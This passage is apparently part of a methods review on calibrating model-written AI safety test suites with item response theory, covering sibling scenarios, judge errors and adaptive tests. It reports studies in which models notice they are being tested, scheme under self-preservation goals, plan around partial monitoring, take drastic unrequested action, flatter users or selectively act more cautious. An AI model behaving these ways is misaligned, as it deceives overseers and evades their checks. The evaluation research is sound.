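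*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) had models play participants in psychology experiments and worded the instructions in three ways that contained the same information. Scores differed by 1.3 to 13.3 points between the best and worst wording, depending on the model and the experiment. Changing the design of the simulated participant, which was expected to affect scores, moved them by 3.2 to 24.4 points. In one of the four comparisons, the wording had three quarters as much effect as the design.

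A scenario's setting can also trigger harmful answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned in a way that made it give some harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Adding a code template or a note about Python programming before the same questions raised the rate of such answers. A person would find the addition odd but irrelevant. A test suite that never mentioned code would have underestimated the problem.

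The closest thing in AI safety to a field trial of siblings comes from Petri, Anthropic's tool for open-ended audits. One model improvises a conversation with the tested model from a short written instruction. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the developers revised these instructions because models often recognized that they were being tested. They added specific names and places, removed phrases that implied a lack of oversight, and made opportunities for bad behavior subtler and placed them later. They also added a classifier that made the auditing model rewrite implausible messages. They then ran the old and new versions on ten models.

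The revised instructions alone reduced the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were in a test by a median of 21.7%, and the revisions and the classifier together reduced it by 47.3%. Rates of most bad behavior hardly changed, but unprompted initiative, meaning drastic action that nobody asked for, became less common in several models. Anthropic concluded from the transcripts that some models had probably missed the opportunity to act because mundane material now surrounded it. The edits were meant to make the scenarios more realistic, but they also made the test of this behavior harder.

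## Item response models fitted to AI safety benchmarks

Petri's developers had no scale for measuring how much harder their rewritten scenarios had become. Exam boards get such a scale from calibration. In 2026, several teams tried calibrating safety benchmarks, which are published collections of test prompts, with AI models as the test-takers.

### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these calibrations in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They ran eight benchmarks with 5,255 items on 192 chat models from more than 30 developers. Each model answered each item once, set to pick its most likely words. Each benchmark's own judge, either a language model or a simple text search, marked the answers pass or fail. The team dropped items on which every model got the same mark and a few that had no valid answers, which left 5,067.

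They then fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. On most of them, a pass means refusing a harmful request, so ability is a model's tendency to refuse, and a difficult item is a request that only strict models refuse.

The team also tested a simpler version in which all items have the same discrimination. A likelihood ratio test rejected it on all eight benchmarks, and the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each one. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a statistical model for every number it has to estimate, still favored equal discrimination on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the two-parameter version needs 200 to 1,300 extra numbers per benchmark and they had only about 170 sets of answers to estimate them from. The items probably do differ in discrimination, but 170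 sets of answers are too few to establish by how much.

### Too few test-takers

Small samples exaggerate discrimination. If, by luck, every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits the answers better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With hundreds of items and fewer than 200 models, some items will separate the models this cleanly by chance, and a developer who picks the most discriminating items will pick those.

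Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting the AI models into two random halves and calibrating the items separately on each. The 25 most discriminating items in one half kept an average of 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a more varied set. At those rates, an item with an estimate of 4.0 in the first half would typically fall to about 1.1 in the second on AdvBench and 1.5 on HarmBench.

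The team then added priors, assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values unless the data strongly support the extremes. The item cloning model similarly pulls a sibling's difficulty towards the family average. With priors, the top 25 items kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. Some of this gain is automatic, because the priors pull the estimates from both halves towards the same middle value. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which also used priors, split 102 models into halves and found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the discriminations estimated from each half. A correlation of that size is enough to broadly separate good items from poor ones, but not to rank the best.

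The number of models also overstates the number of independent test-takers, because models from one company share training data and methods. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, therefore groups its 13 models by their four developers when estimating their abilities. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) included only models whose right and wrong answers correlated at less than 0.8 with those of every other model, which left 114.

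Repeated rollouts reduce the effect of chance variation in a model's answers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) simulated answers that depended on a single trait. With one answer per prompt, the main component captured only 24% of the variance, because chance flips hid the pattern. Averaging ten answers per prompt raised this to 73%. Some noise of this kind remains even when models pick their most likely words. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected the same models' answers again, the typical model got a different mark on 2.8% of the items in one benchmark and on 25% in another, whose judge was sensitive to small changes in wording. Ten rollouts per scenario would reduce this noise but would not make up for a shortage of distinct models.

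### One safety score or several

Calibrating eight benchmarks gives each AI model eight ability estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores, looking for a smaller number of underlying traits that could produce the correlations among these estimates. One trait explained 47% of the variance in ability, two explained 69% and three 77%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items kept | Trait |
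|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
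| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity measure | 817 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text search | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling potentially harmful health requests | Text search | 200 | Contextual harm |

The trait names are the team's own summaries and fit loosely. For example, Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but is grouped with TruthfulQA. The two benchmarks in the third group are the only ones the team marked by text search, so this trait may partly reflect the marking method. The statistical criteria also did not all support three traits, and the team treats two as the robust minimum.

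The OR-Bench-Hard result matters most for anyone who wants a single safety score. A model passes an OR-Bench-Hard item by answering a harmless request, and abilities on this benchmark correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 50% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 60% and answers 80%. Averaging the two rates gives both models 70%, which hides that A refuses half of all harmless requests and B answers 40% of harmful ones. If a suite contains three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, A scores 80% and B scores 65%, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it refuse more of everything.

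Conflicting benchmarks also make the combined score harder to estimate. Using 25 well-chosen items, the team estimated a ranking of the models that had a correlation of 0.79 with their ranking on the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. When they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusal, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refused every request would get full marks.

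A single benchmark can mix traits as well. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the four parts of HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, that seem to measure refusal. In three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the 81 models. Its 398 usable items include direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best statistical model with one trait gave a typical probability of 72% to marks held out from fitting, while a model with a separate trait for each kind of item gave 77%. The copyright items stood out most, probably because a language model can only reproduce text that it has memorized. Without them, a second trait still helped, but only by about one percentage point.

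Combining several traits into one score can also create apparent differences between companies. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability, 13 items favored one company. When they matched the models separately on each kind of item, only one did. This is consistent with the single score having created the apparent differences, though the separate scores could also have absorbed real ones.

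Zhang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that safety is mainly one trait. They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of 16 models, and the first factor was 7.4 times as strong as the second. On another dataset the ratio was 3.3, barely above their threshold of 3. Their prompts included no test of over-refusal or truthfulness, which explains much of the disagreement. The choice of models may explain more. Some configurations of xAI's Grok complied with up to 28% of the prompts, while no configuration from another company exceeded 12%. A few models that comply far more often on every topic will make one trait look dominant.

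### When more of a tendency is not better

In the two-parameter model, the chance of a pass always rises with ability. This suits arithmetic, but a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each item a band of acceptable tendencies, from b_l to b_u, and multiply two logistic curves:

P = A / [(1 + exp(−a(θ − b_l))) × (1 + exp(−a(b_u − θ)))]

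Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that P reaches 1 in the middle of the band. The team also steepens the curve for narrow bands. With a band from −2 to 2 and a starting slope of 1, a model in the middle succeeds every time, a model at θ = 2 about 54% of the time, and a model at θ = 3 about 17%. If either limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the two-parameter curve.

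In one of the team's examples, a model with a preference for red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes the model fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does, so a wider range of preference strengths passes. Refusal could work the same way. A harmful request sets a lower limit on strictness and a harmless one sets an upper limit, so HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard could share a scale without assuming that more refusal is better.

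Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set the bands instead of estimating them from responses. The model read each item with a rubric describing seven levels, from −3 to +3, and judged where the limits lay. This avoids the shortage of test-takers, but the scale depends on a language model's estimate of difficulty, which was a poor guide for exam questions.

To test the method, the team instructed 12 models to show each of four tendencies, such as risk aversion, at each of the seven levels. The estimated tendency had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level for most combinations of model and tendency. In a few cases the estimate hardly changed with the instructed level, which could mean that the model ignored the instructions or that the measure failed. Because the instructions and the rubrics use the same seven levels, the high correlations partly reflect consistent descriptions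 of those levels.

As a more demanding check, the team tested whether the estimates improve predictions on ordinary tasks. They predicted which questions in six existing benchmarks a model would get right, first from 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires and then from those ratings plus the tendencies. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right ranks above one it got wrong. Adding tendencies raised AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. When all six benchmarks were in its training data, the gain was 0.0015, which could be chance. Tendencies therefore carry some information about how a model will behave elsewhere, but these gains are small.

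### Short and adaptive tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three traits, using items that provide a lot of information across the models' range of ability. They calibrated the items on 75% of the models, tested the other 25%, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The table compares their tests with random sets of 25 items.

| Trait | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
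|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The error is the typical difference from the full score, so an error of 0.047 is about five percentage points. Choosing items carefully helped with the first two traits but hardly at all with the third.

Adaptive tests of ten items reproduced scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and cut the cost of running these benchmarks by 97% to 99%. But with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

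Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, studied six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. They looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of ten held-out models correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Items | Length of adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
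| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The results vary greatly by benchmark. Six adaptively chosen items were enough on AIR-Bench. Random items did slightly better than adaptive ones on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where the adaptive test never reached 0.90. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive tests help most when a few items discriminate far better than the rest. This explains some of the pattern, but SimpleSafetyTests also gained a lot from adaptive testing, even though its items discriminate fairly evenly.

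They also argue that item response models can separate AI models near the top of the scale. On the Anthropic Red Team prompts, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that range comes from the logistic scale, which stretches small differences near 100%. A model with one unsafe answer in 1,000 has a logit of 6.9, and a second unsafe answer lowers it to 6.2. Differences between the safest models can therefore depend on one or two responses.

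Short tests can be built only after the items are calibrated, which took Fonseca Rivera and colleagues about a million responses. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the estimates describe how items behave with a particular set of models and are not properties of the items, so newer models may need a new calibration. Short tests also leave out items that nearly every past model passed, so in safety work they could miss a new model that starts failing those items.

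Calibrated items let evaluators check whether a model's pattern of passes and failures is improbable, which a plain pass rate cannot show. In trials by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, this check flagged 80% to 100% of runs in which a prompt had told the model to act more cautiously on only some of the items. It also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

### Finding wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel used calibration to look for errors in the benchmarks. They tested their 114 models on 20,986 items, mostly factual multiple-choice questions and comparisons of which response is better. Their statistical model adds a ceiling to the three-parameter formula, which limits how likely even the strongest AI model is to match the official answer. They fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 100% and once with a ceiling of zero, which makes stronger models less likely to match the official answer.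 If the zero-ceiling version fits better, the official answer is probably wrong.

GPT-5.4, after weighing the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 items this test ranked as most suspicious had a wrong answer key. This check is somewhat circular, because the method also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key, but Land and Bikel read flagged items themselves and found clear mistakes. For example, the official answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

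Some mistakes had spread from older datasets to newer ones, sometimes across many generated variants of the same question. Such variants all have the same wrong answer key and may look perfectly consistent with one another, so zero spread within a family of variants is no evidence that the family is sound.

The method is harder to apply to behavioral suites. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items, many of them safety questions, because all the generative models gave the same answer. And if stronger models fail a behavioral scenario more often, the answer key may be wrong, or the stronger models may actually behave worse. Somebody has to read the transcripts to find out which.

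### Generated families remain uncalibrated

All these calibrations assume that once a model's ability is known, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists paraphrases, duplicates and items that share a context among the common violations, and sibling scenarios are all of these to some degree. If a model that fails one sibling tends to fail the others because of something specific to their template, their agreement can inflate the estimates of discrimination. An adaptive test would then pick several siblings in a row and count much the same evidence several times.

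Zhang and colleagues come closest to analyzing item families, since each of their 315 prompts has versions in ten languages. Their model splits the difficulty of a translated prompt into three parts: the difficulty of the English original, the general effect of the language, and a gap specific to that prompt in that language. Their anchor items are 40 prompts whose difficulty hardly changed between languages. The prompt-specific gap was larger than the general effect of the language for 44% of the remaining prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, but for only 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

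A few of the largest gaps came from bad translations, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall. The method also assumes that most gaps are close to zero, which helps to find a few odd prompts but would understate the spread within a family. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that discrimination estimates were fairly consistent within a language but agreed poorly between translations of the same items, so a developer cannot safely copy a parent's discrimination to its siblings.

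Newer projects use language models to write items for calibrated scales, but they check the items without giving them to test-takers. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), which audits models for hidden biases, language models wrote the items, other language models scored their quality, and the team kept the items that scored above a threshold.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further by giving each item an intended difficulty. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items for 28 tendencies, including cooperativeness and need for power. Each item was meant to separate two neighboring levels on a scale from −3 to +3, which makes the level a radical. GPT-5.1 then judged what range of levels would lead to the right choice, without seeing the intended range. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends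 were within one level for 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 6% for psychopathy to 62% for cooperativeness.

An error of one level is large on a seven-level scale, and two language models can agree and both be wrong. Romero and colleagues state that the comparison does not estimate any AI system's tendency, because no model answered the items. Yet their collection has the structure of item families. They wrote items for ten contexts per tendency, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, and for six pairs of levels. If the contexts are evenly represented, a set of 420 items contains seven siblings for every combination of context and pair of levels. Nobody can tell whether those seven are equally difficult until AI models answer them.

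## Calibration practices for model-written behavioral suites

Exam programs learn whether sibling items are equally hard by trying them on people and analyzing the answers. Developers of behavioral suites can try scenarios on AI models in much the same way, and six practices from exam development would help. Each needs adapting, because exam methods assume large numbers of unrelated test-takers who give right or wrong answers to fixed questions.

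### Listing and crossing what varies

Suppose a developer wants more scenarios like the one in which a user wrongly insists that the side of Ann's lawn is 6.8 meters. Before asking a language model to write them, the developer lists the radicals and the incidentals. The radicals might be whether the user is upset, whether the user has already handed in the homework, and whether the user invites correction. The incidentals might be the user's name and whether Ann is planting a lawn or laying a carpet. The developer then crosses the radicals, combining each value of one with each value of the others, to get eight versions. Without crossing, every upset user might also have handed in the homework, and the developer couldn't tell which of the two made the model agree.

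Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, used this approach to study scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users want. Language models wrote 400 scenarios, each with a harmless task, software tools and files. The team then varied whether the agent also has a long-term goal such as self-preservation, whether it is under pressure to pursue that goal, how much the instructions hint at ways of doing so, and which parts of its work are monitored. Among the five agents they tested, adding the long-term goal increased scheming the most. Since the same scenario can appear with and without the goal, differences between scenarios are unlikely to explain this increase.

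The number of versions grows quickly when all features are crossed. With two settings each for the goal and the pressure and three each for the hints and the monitoring, each scenario has 36 versions, so 400 scenarios have 14,400. A developer can avoid most of these by crossing only features that might interact and varying the others one at a time from a standard version.

The generator will also vary things that are on neither list, such as the length of the user's messages. One solution is the hybrid method that Kıyak and Kononowicz used for medical questions. A language model proposes values for each slot, and ordinary software assembles the text. If that makes the scenarios too stiff, the developer can let the model write freely, then measure length and similar properties and include them in the analysis.

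Writing a radical into the prompt does not ensure that the scenario has the intended effect. In Romero and colleagues' collection of multiple-choice items, a second language model judged which levels of a tendency would lead to the right choice. Its judgment matched the intended range exactly for 52% to 60% of the items meant to separate a strong bias from an extreme one, but only 8% to 9% of those meant to separate a neutral system from a slightly biased one. Developers of safety tests often care about slight biases, so they should treat an intended level as a guess until models have answered the items.

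Some features also have effects that do not rise steadily. In several closed models, Ruan and colleagues found more scheming when only the agent's actions were monitored. They suggest that partial monitoring may work as a constraint to plan around rather than a deterrent. A suite that compared only no monitoring with full monitoring would miss this, so a feature whose effect might not rise steadily needs at least three levels.

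The tendency itself can cause a similar problem. A model that contradicts every user would get a perfect score on the lawn scenarios but be useless as a tutor. The two-sided curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues proposed allows for this, but it needs an upper and a lower limit for each item. A simpler remedy is to add sibling items in which the user gives the correct figure of 5.8 meters and asks for confirmation. The developer then reports two rates, one for agreeing with mistakes and one for disputing correct answers.

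### Running several siblings from each family

For each combination of radicals, the developer generates several siblings and runs each of them several times. Reruns require no new scenarios, but they help less when most of the variation is between tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for coding tasks, meaning that 59% to 95% of the variance in single results came from differences between tasks. Reruns can only reduce the remainder. Even an unlimited number of them would shrink the standard error of an average score by 23% at the lower figure and by 3% at the higher one.

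Tasks for AI agents can be just as lopsided. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) analyzed results on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task and model. On most tasks, a model passed either all ten attempts or none. Conversations vary more from run to run, as those of the voice agents in *EVA-Bench* did. A small pilot with a few siblings and a few reruns of each will show a developer which pattern applies.

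Simulated users that adapt, like Bloom's, in effect make each rollout a new item. Gupta and colleagues' fixed single-turn prompts avoid this, but they can't test whether a model gives in after repeated complaints. For longer conversations, the developer can define the item as the scenario plus a particular simulated user, including its model version and instructions. The elicitation rate is then an average over all the conversations this user might have, and differences between conversations become part of the rerun noise.

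That definition has to include the maximum number of turns, because Bloom's simulated user keeps trying until it elicits the behavior or runs out of turns. A model with a 10% chance of giving in at each turn will give in within five turns 41% of the time, and a model with a 20% chance will do so 67% of the time. Raising the limit from one turn to five would therefore widen the gap between the two models from 10 to 26 points.

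Cost is the other obstacle. Ten siblings with five rollouts each is 50 rollouts per family, or 2,500 for a suite of 50 families. That may be cheap for short chats, but Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to solve. For such tasks, a developer can run fewer siblings and accept the risk of assuming that all families have the same spread, as Geerlings and colleagues suggested for exams.

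### Reporting the mean and the spread

Suppose the developer runs five lawn siblings 20 times each, and the model agrees with the user's mistake in 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 70% of the rollouts. In another family, the five rates are 25%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 35%. Both families average 30%, so a suite that reports only averages would show the same result for both.

As with exam siblings, the developer finds the spread by subtracting chance variation. For the uneven family, the variance among the five rates is 738 squared percentage points. With 20 rollouts per sibling, chance accounts for about 80 of that. The spread is the square root of the remaining 658, or about 26 percentage points.

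| | Uneven family | Even family |
|---|---|---|
| Average elicitation rate | 30% | 30% |
| Standard deviation of the five observed rates | 27 points | 4 points |
| Standard deviation expected from chance alone | 9 points | 10 points |
| Estimated within-family spread | 26 points | None detectable |
| Standard error of the average | 12 points | 4.6 points |

The standard error of the uneven family's average is 27 / √5, or about 12 points, because the trial sampled only five siblings. Pooling all 100 rollouts as if they were independent would give √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 points, which is suitable for the even family. Dividing that family's standard deviation of 4 points by √5 would give a smaller error, but its five rates are unusually close together. Even identical siblings would produce rates this close only about one time in 40.

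The results are strong evidence that the model agrees often in some versions of the situation and rarely in others, because chance would almost never produce rates from 5% to 70% if the siblings were equivalent. They are only weak evidence about the family as a whole. With five siblings, the 95% interval for the average runs from about zero to 64%. If a developer's safety policy required action above 50%, the developer could not conclude that the model was below the limit, although the pooled interval of 21% to 39% would suggest it was.

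The result does not support comparisons that use fresh siblings either. If the developer tested the same model on two separate sets of five siblings, the two averages would typically differ by about 17 points. If the developer retrained the model and also generated new scenarios, a fall from 30% to 15% could therefore easily occur even if retraining had no effect. Running the old and new models on the same five siblings reduces the standard error of the difference to about 5.5 points, but the conclusion then applies only to those five.

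Because the siblings had similar rates, the developer can report 30% with a standard error of about 5 points and replace old siblings with new ones. The siblings may still differ, however. With five siblings and 20 rollouts each, a standard test would miss a true spread of 14 points about half the time, and a spread that large would raise the standard error to nearly 8 points.

The developer could have spent the same 100 rollouts better. The table uses the spread and the rerun noise from the example.

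| Siblings | Rollouts of each | Standard error, uneven family | Standard error, even family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 200 | 11.5 | 1.4 |

In the last row, ten times as many rollouts of the same five siblings hardly improve the estimate for the uneven family. Running each of 100 siblings once gives the most precise average, but the developer can't estimate the spread between siblings because it is mixed with rerun noise. Twenty siblings with five rollouts each is a reasonable compromise.

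*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the interval around a score reaches a width set in advance. Applying this rule to each sibling separately would lead to thousands of reruns and leave the family's average as uncertain as before. The developer should instead apply it to the interval around the family's average and add siblings.

Partial pooling, the method behind the item cloning model, improves estimates for individual siblings by moving each one toward the family average. In the uneven family, the estimates move only slightly because the spread is large. The estimate for the most effective sibling falls from 70% to 66%, and the estimate for the least effective rises from 5% to 8%. In the even family, all five estimates become 30%.

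### Tools for partial pooling

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, makes software called *HiBayES* for this kind of analysis. It reads the logs of Inspect, the institute's program for running evaluations. The analyst describes how the data are nested, for example rollouts within scenarios within topics, and the software estimates all the levels together. Luettgau and colleagues at the institute recommend it particularly when there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation, because conventional tests are unreliable with so few.

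The largest group of questions can dominate an average. In one example from HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. HiBayES put the overall figure halfway between the two scores. A behavioral suite has the same problem if one family has 50 siblings and another has five.

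For GAIA, they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and fitted better than a model without that variation. In terms of item families, the siblings' rates vary around the family average p, and a parameter φ (phi) sets how tightly they cluster:

spread = √(p(1 − p) / (φ + 1))

For the uneven family, φ is about 2.2. As φ grows, the spread of rates among siblings shrinks towards zero. This model works better for behavioral suites than a normal distribution of rates because it can represent families in which most siblings rarely elicit the behavior and a few nearly always do.

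In the first two published examples, the prior implies that the spread between domains is probably below 0.2 logits, but the uneven family's spread is about 1.4 logits. Because the family has only five siblings, copying that prior would make it look more even than it is. A prior based on similar families that the developer has already calibrated would be better.

Luettgau and colleagues also treat two AI models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies inside the wider one. Suppose the uneven and even families were results from two different models. The interval of 21% to 39% lies inside the interval of 0% to 64%, so the models would count as equivalent, mainly because the developer had measured one imprecisely. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance avoids this problem.

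### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume the judge's verdicts are correct, but its mistakes can look like differences between siblings. Suppose the tested model flatters the user in 30% of rollouts of both a blunt and a subtle sibling. If the judge catches 90% of the real cases in the blunt sibling and 50% in the subtle one, and wrongly reports flattery in 5% of the rollouts without it, the measured rates will be 31% and 19%.

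Rerunning a judge won't reveal its systematic errors, because a judge can be consistently wrong. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared ratings of the same responses by 151 people and three judge models. Across the tested models, the average ratings from people and from judges correlated at 0.51. The judges' ratings of wordiness tracked word count much more closely (0.87) than people's did (0.44). If a judge is that sensitive to length, a sibling item that prompts longer answers may get a different score for that reason alone.

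The best remedy is to have people label some transcripts from every family, especially from its highest- and lowest-scoring siblings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that analysts commonly run statistics directly on raw judge scores, and offers software that corrects for the judge's errors. The basic correction subtracts the judge's overcount, measured on a random sample that people also labeled. If a judge finds the behavior in 30% of 1,000 transcripts and overcounts by five percentage points in the labeled sample, the corrected rate is 25%. The margin of error must also include the uncertainty from the labeled sample. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes another framework for assessing a judge's reliability while answering the evaluator's main question.

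### Repairing, splitting or dropping a family

A developer should decide what to do with uneven families before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer could easily drop a scenario because it makes a model look bad, or keep one because it would attract attention. One possible rule is to investigate any family with an estimated spread above ten points. Such a rule requires a large enough trial. Five siblings with 20 rollouts each would often miss a spread of ten points, while 20 siblings with 20 rollouts each would detect a spread of eight points about half the time.

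The developer should next look for a feature that explains the difference. Suppose the user is upset in the two lawn siblings with rates of 45% and 70%, and calm in the other three. The developer can repair the template by making every user calm, or split it into two families, whose averages would be 58% and 12%. But splitting any family into its high and low siblings reduces the spread within each group, whether or not the explanation is right. Meisner and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to explain uneven ACT families from eight siblings each. The developer should therefore generate new siblings, half with upset users and half with calm ones, and split the family only if the gap appears again.

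Exam developers lose little by dropping an uneven family because they want a fair score and have other questions. In a safety test, however, the sibling that elicits the behavior 70% of the time may be the most important finding. If it describes a plausible situation and the judge scored it correctly, the model does behave badly in that situation. Developers should therefore drop a scenario only if it is faulty, such as when the task is impossible or the judge can't score it, and never because of its elicitation rate alone.

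Filtering by results can also make scenarios look more effective than they are. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when it included a long-term goal and a light hint. This is a sensible way to find situations in which scheming is possible, but it inflates the measured rates. If each of the four models had a 5% chance of scheming in a scenario, the scenario would have a 19% chance of passing the filter, and on a rerun the rate would usually fall back to about 5%. The filter also removes scenarios in which current models don't scheme but later ones might. A developer can address both problems by measuring rates with new rollouts after filtering and keeping a random sample of the rejected scenarios in the suite.

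Automatic screening before any trial can change a suite in less visible ways. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, had language models write 32,000 personality questions and screened them with several reasonable combinations of software. The final 40-question forms always covered all 20 intended topics, but forms built with different text-comparison models shared a median of only six questions. Some earlier screening steps removed every question on an intended attribute even though the summary statistics improved. After any screening, a developer should therefore count how many siblings remain for each combination in the crossed list of radicals.

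### Letting trial results steer the generator

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, automated the whole cycle of generating, trialing and selecting items. Their method, generative evolving testing of values (GETA), measures how well AI models conform to human values on social bias, ethics and toxicity. They developed it because fixed benchmarks may leak into training data and become too easy for new models. They first trained a language model to write items of a requested difficulty, using 15,000 items from existing datasets. The test then repeats these steps ten times for each of eight models:

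1. Estimate the model's current level of value conformity, θ in an item response model.
2. Ask the generator for 100 new items with a difficulty equal to that level, where an item provides the most information.
3. Have all eight models answer them, and estimate the items' actual difficulties from the answers.
4. Use the ten items closest to the requested difficulty to update the estimate of θ.
5. Collect the items whose difficulty missed the target by more than 0.5, and use them to retrain the generator.

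The last step is the most useful one for other suite builders to copy, because it feeds information about what is difficult for models back to the generator. Most projects never do this.

Jiang and colleagues checked GETA's scores by correlating them with public safety leaderboards. They report an average correlation of 0.89, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If they rescaled in the usual way, by adding one and halving, this is an ordinary correlation of 0.78. With eight models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of that size runs from about 0.2 to 0.96.

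Their comparisons suggest that the estimation method matters more than the new items. When they replaced the generator with a fixed pool of existing items, the overall figure fell only from 0.875 to 0.859. When they instead replaced their estimation method, which includes priors, with plain maximum likelihood, it fell to 0.49, which means no relationship on the rescaled measure. This agrees with what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found when they added priors to safety benchmarks.

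Another weakness of GETA is that it estimates each item's difficulty from the answers of only eight models, so some of the ten selected items are close to the target by luck. It also calibrates items individually rather than in families, so a developer can't use it to find out which feature made an item difficult. A suite builder could combine the approaches by asking the generator for several siblings with a stated set of radicals, estimating the family's difficulty from all of them, and retraining the generator on families that missed their target.

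A full run takes considerable computation. Under the published settings, the generator writes 8,000 items and all eight models answer them, although each model's score is based on about 150 items.

### Keeping anchor scenarios

AI developers replace their models within months, often while also upgrading the models that write scenarios, play the user and judge the results. If the elicitation rate then changes, developers can't tell which replacement caused it. Anchor scenarios, which stay the same across versions of a suite, let them separate the causes.

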